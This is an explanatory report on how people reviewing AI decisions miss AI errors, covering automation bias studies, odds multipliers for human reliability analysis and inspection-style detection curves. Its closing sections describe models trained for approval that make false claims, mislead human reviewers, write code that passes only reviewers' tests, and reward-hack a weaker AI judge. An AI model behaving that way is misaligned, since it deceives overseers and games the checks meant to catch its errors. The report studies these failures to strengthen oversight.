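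*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The article also quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

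For an HRA analyst, a visible AI answer is a performance-shaping factor. Its multiplier compares the miss probability with the AI's wrong answer in view, *m₁*, and the miss probability for the same cases without it, *m₀*:

multiplier = [m₁ / (1 − m₁)] ÷ [m₀ / (1 − m₀)]

This effect is expressed as an odds ratio, as in SPAR-H's adjustment formula. To estimate it, researchers need people to judge cases that the AI gets wrong, both with and without its help.

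### Judgements with and without AI help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected the largest such dataset for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on a crowdsourcing platform. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. For each question, three people answered unaided, three answered with one form of AI help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

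In the first form of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons. People saw them in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage them from simply accepting its top answer. In the second form, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's partial answers |
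|---|---|---|
| Model wrong: unaided committees correct | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model wrong: aided committees correct | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Model right: change in committee accuracy | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| All questions: unaided committees correct | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions: aided committees correct | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Unaided committees corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors, while committees that had its help corrected about 280. With that help, accuracy rose 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right and fell 16.1 points on the 34.7% it got wrong, so overall accuracy fell by only about 0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1). An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen almost no effect.

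In one question, an AI assistant had told a user they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. Asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's help included both that reading and the argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three aided raters chose the wrong answer. Such errors were common on two of the datasets. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on deception questions and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user preferred.

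The comparison is observational because Shi and colleagues ran the aided and unaided conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the answer recorded as the model's. Individual raters were also less accurate with help on questions the model got wrong, by 12.6 points with Sonnet and 10.8 with Gemini when datasets are weighted equally, so voting doesn't explain the drop.

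Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that models often failed. They required a model to score below 70% in a trial run, since people can't add much to a model that is nearly always right. In the running case, the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, which gives reviewers much better reason to trust it, so the effect of seeing its answer could be larger than in this study.

### Multiplying odds or probabilities

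With Sonnet's help, the probability that people missed an error rose from 0.633 to 0.794, which multiplied the odds of a miss by 2.2. With Gemini's help, it rose from 0.638 to 0.782, which doubled the odds. The probabilities themselves grew by factors of only 1.25 and 1.23 because people already missed most of the errors unaided, which left little room for an increase.

Committees without AI help had a much lower error rate in one subset of the data, where people judged detailed plans for unsafe household tasks. They were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for committees with Sonnet's help and 84.9% for those with Gemini's. With Sonnet's help, the odds of an error were 2.02 times as high and the probability was 1.83 times as high. With Gemini's help, the odds were 1.55 times as high and the probability was 1.47 times as high.

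Analysts usually have to apply a multiplier from one task to another, so it matters which form carries over better. The table shows the aided miss probability predicted for one set of questions using the multiplier from the other.

| Help from | Multiplier taken from | Applied to | Predicted by probability ratio | Predicted by odds | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Questions the model got wrong | Unsafe plans | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
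| Sonnet | Unsafe plans | Questions the model got wrong | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | Questions the model got wrong | Unsafe plans | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemini | Unsafe plans | Questions the model got wrong | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The odds multiplier predicts more accurately than the probability ratio in three of the four rows, and the probability ratio gives an impossible prediction in the second row. Odds are therefore the better choice, but the test is weak because only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided and because the figures for unsafe plans include plans that the model judged correctly. Including those plans dilutes the effect of wrong advice, so the close match for Sonnet is partly luck.

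The same results bear on whether an AI's error should count as the first failure in the dependence equations of THERP and SPAR-H. In those equations, a reviewer misses a fixed share of the errors they would otherwise have caught: 5% under low dependence, about 14% under moderate dependence and 50% under high dependence. On the questions that the models got wrong, committees caught 44% fewer errors with Sonnet's help and 40% fewer with Gemini's, which is close to high dependence. On the unsafe plans, the reductions were 9% and 5%, which is between low and moderate dependence, so no single level fits both sets of results.

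SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for misleading information fits worse. By the odds formula, it would raise the miss probability on the unsafe plans from 0.10 to 0.85, but the highest observed value was 0.19.

### Why the baseline matters

Many experiments on automation bias never test people without AI. They compare wrong advice with correct advice, which gives a larger multiplier than comparing wrong advice with no advice, because correct advice makes people more accurate than they would be alone.

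In a well-known mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains that a computer system suggested how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale, and that some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time after correct suggestions. After wrong ones, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The odds of error were therefore about 16, 12 and 5 times higher, respectively, after a wrong suggestion than after a correct one.

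*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Each report had one version with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong one, and no resident saw both. Junior residents chose the right management 77.3% of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones, while senior residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. When the case described a cancer, junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% with sensible estimates to 48% with wrong ones.

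In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The table shows the average scores.

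| | Unmodified advice | Errors in half the cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of the second group's six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The odds multiplier compared with correct advice would then be 5.9 instead of 3.0.

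A multiplier measured against correct advice has two parts:

odds(wrong advice) / odds(correct advice) = [odds(wrong advice) / odds(unaided)] × [odds(unaided) / odds(correct advice)]

The multiplier of 16 for inexperienced mammogram readers combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. If these readers would have been right 70% of the time unaided, for instance, the multiplier would split into factors of 9.5 for harm and 1.7 for benefit. An analyst who applied the full 16 to an unaided miss probability would count the benefit of correct advice as extra harm from wrong advice.

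Comparing error rates after wrong and correct advice overstates the effect of wrong advice, and does so more if the two kinds of advice concern different cases. In the data from Shi and colleagues, committees with Sonnet's help were wrong on 79% of the questions that the model got wrong and on about 16% of those it got right, so their odds of error were about 20 times as high when the model was wrong. That multiplier is the product of three factors. Wrong advice contributes 2.2 and the benefit of correct advice contributes 1.6. The remaining 5.6 arises because the questions the model gets wrong are also harder for people working alone.

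*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has the right baseline because its nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in the same 20 brain scans once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers correctly rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 of 30 without AI and 14 of 30 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 of 30 both times. Across all nine readers, the odds of error were 2.1 times as high with AI, about the same multiplier as for the crowdsourced raters.

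| Group | Compared with | Miss probability before | Miss probability with wrong AI advice | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced raters, Sonnet's help | No AI | 0.63 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Crowdsourced raters, Gemini's help | No AI | 0.64 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| Brain scans, all readers | No AI | 0.38 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | No AI | 0.37 | 0.77 | 5.7 |
| Brain scans, very experienced readers | No AI | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
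| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | Correct advice | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Correct advice | 0.20 | 0.55 | 4.8 |
| Breast-imaging reports, junior residents | Correct advice | 0.23 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Breast-imaging reports, senior residents | Correct advice | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Written cases, physicians (estimated) | Correct advice | 0.10 | 0.38 | 5.9 |

An analyst whose task closely resembles one of these experiments can use its miss probability with wrong advice directly, without a multiplier, because that probability describes people who have seen the AI's wrong answer. Few organisations will find such a close match, and even then the experiments planted errors far more often than a good AI system makes them.

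### A multiplier for the running case

A reasonable starting assumption is that seeing the AI's answer doubles a reviewer's odds of a miss. The studies that also tested reviewers without the AI's answer suggest a multiplier from about 1 for experts to about 6 for novices. The figure for novices is very uncertain because it comes from only 30 readings.

| Unaided miss probability | Errors missed per day, unaided | With a multiplier of 2 | With a multiplier of 6 |
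|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| 0.42 (HEART) | 8.4 | 11.8 | 16.3 |
| 0.67 (SPAR-H) | 13.4 | 16.0 | 18.5 |

The second and third rows use the earlier HEART and SPAR-H estimates, which don't account for the influence of the AI's answer. The multiplier shouldn't be applied to THERP's values for routine checking, which already seem to allow for trust in the work being checked, or to a miss probability measured among reviewers who could see the AI's decisions.

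### When AI help reduces errors

AI help can still reduce the total number of errors if the AI is usually right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for one against more than a dozen legal requirements. An audit of 188 granted requests found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

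Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the passages it relied on, which students could open in the original files. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. Across all requirements, they caught 75 of 89 defects, while unaided students caught 67 of 89. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint.

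Even in this study, students relied on some wrong recommendations. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unaided students tended to judge the same items correctly slightly more often. Seeing the recommendations still helped overall because the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements.

Medical trials have also found benefits. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial of breast screening in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Sánchez rates the evidence of benefit in detection tasks as stronger than the evidence of harm from reliance, which comes from single studies or weaker designs. People can also rely on AI too little. In another trial Sánchez describes, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74%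 without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

These trials measured overall performance, which can improve even when people stop fewer of the AI's errors. In the running case, suppose that seeing the AI's decisions has the same effect on the odds as Sonnet's help had on committees. The team would miss about 7 errors a day instead of 4, but its false alarms would fall from 98 to about 64, raising its overall accuracy from 89.8% to about 93%. Hiding the AI's decisions would reduce total harm only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

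### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan and colleagues argue that wrong advice does the same harm whatever its source. If so, automation bias is partly the older problem of people accepting wrong advice, and replacing the AI's suggestion with a colleague's would not help. Earlier research on medical diagnosis gives this some support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, from Springer Nature Communities, likewise reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice, and notes that nobody regulates the advice physicians give one another.

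A direct test needs to give reviewers identical advice with different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran one with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for some exercises, which deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which deserved 2. It was randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI system. Teachers then gave their own grade.

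| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

With harsh grades, the AI label made teachers correct less of the error. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%. With lenient grades, the label made no reliable difference.

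On average, teachers' grades were about 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade, even though the list made the fair grade easy to work out. Most of that gap was present whichever label they saw. This partly supports Zwaan and colleagues, because the AI label widened the gap only when the suggested grade was too harsh. But every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would have been without one.

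An HRA analyst would therefore rate whether reviewers see a suggested answer before they judge. Reviewers may miss even more errors if they know the answer came from an AI. An AI's mistakes can also affect more cases, because one system advises on all 1,000 decisions a day, while a mistaken colleague affects only the cases they handle.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. If they then keep to it, the multiplier is 1. Shi and colleagues call this method promising but didn't test it. They cite earlier experiments in which people relied less heavily on a computer's suggestions when they had to think through the problem before accepting one, a technique called cognitive forcing.

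Blind review takes more time. In the court study, unaided students needed about 49 seconds per requirement, compared with 37 for those with the assistant. Reviewers in the running case have only 86 seconds for a whole decision, so those who lose the AI's help may miss more errors because they are rushed. To avoid this, the organisation could reserve blind review for decisions that could do serious harm.

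Someone also has to settle the disagreements between blind reviewers and the AI. In the running case, with a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, they would disagree on 114 decisions a day, and the AI would be wrong in only 16 of them. Automatic rules may not help much. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing between a human's answer and a model's, based mainly on how confident each was. Even the best-performing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources. A second reviewer could look at the 114 disputed decisions, but if that person sees both answers, the AI's answer may influence them too.

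A compromise is to show reviewers the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. In the running case, the screen could show the relevant payslips and rules, and reveal the AI's decision only after the reviewer has made their own.

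### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations can worsen automation bias because a fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations led to the largest fall in accuracy, about 21%, when the AI was wrong. Practising physicians kept their accuracy even then, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

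In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini's partial answers also misled raters on one question. The model broke a comparison of two replies into smaller questions and answered each in favour of the wrong reply. All three raters who saw these answers chose the wrong reply, while all three unaided raters chose the right one. The aided raters took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the unaided raters, so the extra time went into following the model's reasoning.

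Quotations from the source documents seem to work better, because a reviewer can check them. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant around quotations after earlier studies found that verifiable evidence could reduce over-reliance. Their experiment didn't include a version without quotations, so it doesn't show how much difference the quotations made. Quotations also don't help a reviewer notice a relevant document that the AI failed to quote.

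Warnings are the simplest kind of nudge, but the evidence for them is discouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. A standing notice that the AI may make mistakes also appears on all 1,000 decisions, so it doesn't help reviewers identify the 20 that are wrong.

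General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. All 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because everyone had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy course did not reduce over-reliance. It also mentions work by Beck and colleagues in which people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

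There is better evidence that skill in the task itself helps, since wrong advice misled experienced readers less in the brain-scan, mammography and breast-imaging studies. A reviewer who can work out the right answer alone can compare it with the AI's. But the very experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half the cases where the advice was wrong, so an analyst shouldn't assume that experts have a multiplier of 1. In the running case, practice in deciding applications without AI would probably help reviewers more than a course on how language models work.

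### Accountability

Holding reviewers responsible for their decisions could make them check more carefully, but only if they have as much to lose from approving a wrong answer as from overriding a right one. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI have a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt its answer.

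Reviewers may also feel less responsible if they think the AI system shares the blame. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers' views of the grader's responsibility accounted for about 47% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades. Teachers who held the AI more responsible left more of its error in place. Teachers answered the questions about responsibility after grading, so some may have been justifying a grade they had already given.

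An organisation that wants accountability to reduce misses therefore has to review approvals as well as overrides. If managers in the running case ask for a written reason only for overrides, approving is the easier choice for a reviewer with 86 seconds. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of approvals would make the two choices closer in effort, though none of these studies tested that rule.

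## Which AI errors do reviewers catch, and which get through?

A single catch rate doesn't show that some wrong decisions are harder to spot than others. A reviewer may catch nearly every payment with an extra zero but hardly any that are wrong because of a misread date. Engineers who measure how well inspectors find cracks in aircraft and bridges have the same problem, because long cracks are easier to find than short ones. So they estimate the chance of finding a crack as a function of its length, which gives a probability-of-detection (POD) curve.

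### How a POD curve works

The engineers prepare a set of specimens, some with cracks of known length and many with none. Inspectors examine them all without knowing which ones have cracks, and each crack counts as a hit or a miss. The analyst then fits a logistic curve:

ln( POD / (1 − POD) ) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(a)

Here *a* is the crack length, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a hit. The analyst chooses the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

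Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, had 30 inspectors look for the same 70 cracks in painted steel, working outdoors from a lift. The 2,100 hits and misses gave a curve that reached 50% at 1 inch and 90% at 5.5 inches. If the curve has the form above, those two points are enough to recover its constants:

- At 1 inch, ln(a) is 0 and the odds are even, so b₀ = 0.
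- At 5.5 inches, the odds are 9 to 1, so b₁ = ln(9) / ln(5.5) = 1.29.

The odds of finding a crack are then *a* to the power 1.29. This gives a 41% chance of finding a ¾-inch crack and an 89% chance of finding a 5¼-inch one. The inspectors found 46% of the cracks between ½ inch and 1 inch long and 91% of those between 5 and 5½ inches, so the curve fits reasonably well at both ends.

Engineers use a90 to mean the crack length that inspectors find 90% of the time. A test with few cracks or few inspectors could produce an a90 that is too low by luck, so engineers usually quote a90/95, the length at which the lower 95% confidence limit of the probability-of-detection curve reaches 90%. The standard reference for these calculations is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, it also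 covers the trade-off between detection and false calls, which are reports of a crack where there is none.

A probability of detection (POD) curve, like a catch rate, means little without the false-call rate. NASA guidance therefore sets two tests for each combination of inspector and method. The inspector must find more than 90% of flaws of the target size, with 95% confidence, and must keep the false-call rate below a limit, which the guidance recommends setting at 1%.

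Inspectors need to be measured on both the flaws they detect and the false calls they make. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), two airline inspectors had almost the same a90 (the crack length detected 90% of the time), at 0.18 and 0.19 inches. But one made 2 false calls at 382 sound sites and the other made 40.

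### Inspectors with the same training and very different results

The FAA trial tested 12 experienced inspectors from four US airlines, who each spent two days inspecting a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. On the panels, which had 117 cracks beside rivets, the crack length that an inspector had a 90% chance of detecting (a90) ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inches for 11 of the inspectors and was 0.91 inches for the twelfth.

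Video recordings helped explain why the weakest inspector was an outlier. The researchers separated search, in which the inspector notices a mark, from decision, in which the inspector judges whether the mark is a crack. The weakest inspector noticed marks at 49% of the cracked rivets but reported only 44% of those. A colleague noticed 48% and reported them all. On the aircraft itself, the weakest inspector found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws, one of the best results. The FAA report suggests that the cracks in the panels didn't look the way this inspector expected cracks to look.

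An organisation that counts only misses would confuse failures of search with failures of judgement. A reviewer who never opens the payslip needs help with where to look, while one who reads it and misjudges it needs to know what counts as an error. Search was the larger weakness for most of the aircraft inspectors.

The bridge inspectors varied even more. They found between 22 and 60 of the 70 cracks and made between 14 and 268 false calls. Those who made more false calls did not find more cracks. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones. The results were so scattered that Campbell and colleagues could not put a 95% confidence limit on a90.

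Whether inspectors found a crack also depended on its location and cause, as well as its length. All 30 inspectors missed a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld, but 23 found the shortest crack in the trial, which was half an inch long and at a rivet hole. Inspectors were about 16 percentage points less likely to find a crack at a weld, or one caused by bending of the girder, than a crack of the same length at a rivet hole. An extra inch of length made about the same difference.

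### What could take the place of crack length?

To draw a probability-of-detection (POD) curve for AI review, an organisation needs a measure of how hard each error is to find. One possible measure is visibility, meaning whether anything on the reviewer's screen indicates a problem. For example, the screen may show that an automatic check failed but give no sign that a document is missing. Visibility is easy to record, but it has only two or three levels and would change if the screen were redesigned.

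Whether a reviewer catches an error may also depend on how far the AI's answer is from a plausible one. A reviewer will notice £50,000 on a claim for £500 more readily than £540. This measure works well for amounts and dates, but not for a refusal that should have been an approval, because both answers look normal.

The number of checking steps needed to expose an error is a more general measure. A reviewer might find a wrong address by comparing it once with the application form, but might have to add up two payslips and apply a rule about overtime to find that an income is just over the limit. This measure also fits the search curve for time per item, because each extra step uses some of the reviewer's 86 seconds.

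An organisation can choose among the three measures by planting known errors and scoring each one on all three. It can then substitute each score for ln(a) in the formula and see which best predicts the errors reviewers miss.

### Silent and visible defects in code

The coding-agent experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence on these candidates. When a defect was visible, the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified these defects, but overlooking them would have been hard, because nobody could finish the task until the checks passed.

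The silent defects passed the checks, and participants' instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Over the two rounds, participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, but the rate varied widely by defect.

| Program's job | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
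| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
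| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The range from 8% to 75% seems to reflect how readily each task suggests a test that would expose the defect. Anyone who tries each kind of transaction in the billing task will try a refund, but nothing in a list of classes draws attention to the exact minute when one ends and the next begins. Visibility can't explain the range, because all six defects were silent, and neither can the number of checking steps, because a single well-chosen test exposes each defect. This explanation was made after the fact and rests on six defects. Participants fixed the two defects involving entries out of time order at similar rates, which supports it a little.

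Participants' confidence did not reflect difficulty. On a scale of 1 to 5, it averaged 4.1 for the overlapping classes, where only one person in 12 succeeded, and 4.5 for billing.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks. The counts resemble the event tree an HRA analyst would draw.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
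|---|---|---|
| Task with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages. They missed the most defects at the start, when they chose what to check. They nearly always went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 tasks the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Like the aircraft inspectors, they had more trouble searching for defects than deciding whether something was a defect.

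If everyone had checked a task-specific risk and the later stages had gone equally well, participants would have fixed 65% of the defects. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose good checks may also have been better programmers. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

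In the second round, participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but the checks they made were better targeted. They recognised 54% of the silent defects, compared with 31% in the first round. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested upper and lower case, wrote a test for it and saw the program fail.

Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Part of that gap is the time spent repairing a defect after finding it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), as one would expect if they were reading and thinking. A manager who counted keystrokes or messages to the agent would have learned little about who was checking well.

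Self-rated thoroughness was more useful than confidence, at least for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. A rating that is unusually low for a particular reviewer could therefore be a reason to check their work again, but comparing ratings between reviewers would not help.

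### No single size

Even for cracks, length predicts detection only within one kind of inspection. The FAA researchers fitted a curve to 49 cracks from all over the aircraft and estimated that inspectors would find half of 4.5-inch cracks, with a 95% interval of 2 to 72 inches for that length. On the test panels, where every crack was beside a rivet, they estimated that inspectors would find half of the cracks at a length of 0.13 inches, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.14.

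A single curve for all AI errors would probably be just as uninformative. Separate curves for misread dates, wrong amounts and misapplied rules are more likely to be informative, but each needs its own set of planted errors.

In engineering, a90 is valuable partly because a longer crack of the same kind is usually both easier to find and more dangerous, so the cracks that inspectors miss can usually wait until the next inspection. AI errors lack this link, because an error that is hard to find can do as much harm as an obvious one. A wrongful refusal based on a plausible misreading harms the applicant as much as one based on an absurd misreading. The organisation therefore has to record how harmful errors are separately from how hard they are to find, and look for kinds of error that are both.

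Finding one error can also lead a reviewer to miss another. All 12 aircraft inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only 3 reported a clearly visible crack about five inches away. Some may not have looked, and at least one saw no point in looking because the whole frame needed repair. A reviewer who corrects the amount on a decision might similarly miss that the start date is wrong.

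### Errors that survive because they look right

AI errors can become harder to find over time, because developers remove the obvious ones first. Suppose the running case's 20 daily errors consist of 12 visible ones, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 8 silent ones, of which they catch 39%, as in the coding experiment. A new version of the AI then makes 10 fewer visible errors but just as many silent ones.

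| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors per day | 12 | 2 |
| Silent errors per day | 8 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Errors missed | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Overall catch rate | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The AI's error rate halves, but missed errors fall by only 9%, even though reviewers catch each kind of error at the same rate as before. A risk model that kept the old overall catch rate of 0.73 would predict 2.7 missed errors a day instead of the correct 5.0.

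Training can produce new errors that look right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the training rewards those answers too.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Llama-3-8b, that recommended products to shoppers, before and after it was trained for user satisfaction. When its data didn't show whether a product had the desired feature, the model claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

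Training made the model's claims much less useful as evidence. The model had been 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when it was present as when it was absent, but after training it was only 1.4 times as likely. The training appears to have changed what the model claimed more than what it could work out, since its internal probabilities stayed closer to the truth than its statements did. But the experiment used shopping assistants trained to please, and another AI model classified their claims, so it doesn't measure how many errors a professional reviewer would miss.

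In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), reviewers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF training, they approved 41.0% of the wrong answers from before training and 65.1% of those from after, which multiplies the odds of a miss by 2.7.

In a second experiment, reviewers had ten minutes to check each program. A pilot had shown that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available. With this training, the approval rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Some of these programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, so they were silent defects much like those in *Looks Fine to Me*.

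The reading result is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the training setup. The model saw only a short opening section of each story, so it often had no way to know the answer and could only learn to sound convincing. When they corrected the problems in one of the reading experiments, training made the model more accurate. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers, and the original team defends the setup as a realistic case of limited supervision. The critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The strength of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain, so an analyst shouldn't use 2.7 as a standard multiplier.

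### When the model changes

A measurement of a reviewer's skill can go out of date even if the reviewer stays the same, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model, which stayed fixed, to judge its answers. As training went on, the judge approved more answers while fewer of them were correct, and its verdicts became less reliable. A POD curve measured on the early answers would have overstated how well the judge could check the later ones.

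The judge in this experiment was an AI model, and human reviewers may not be fooled in the same way. The experiment does avoid the weakness of the story test, because the model could in principle solve the problems it received. It still approved some wrong answers.

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The same model also learned to argue against each answer, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. A short criticism attached to each AI decision might help human reviewers choose the right check, which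 most participants in the coding experiment failed to do. It could also raise false alarms, so a trial would have to measure both effects.

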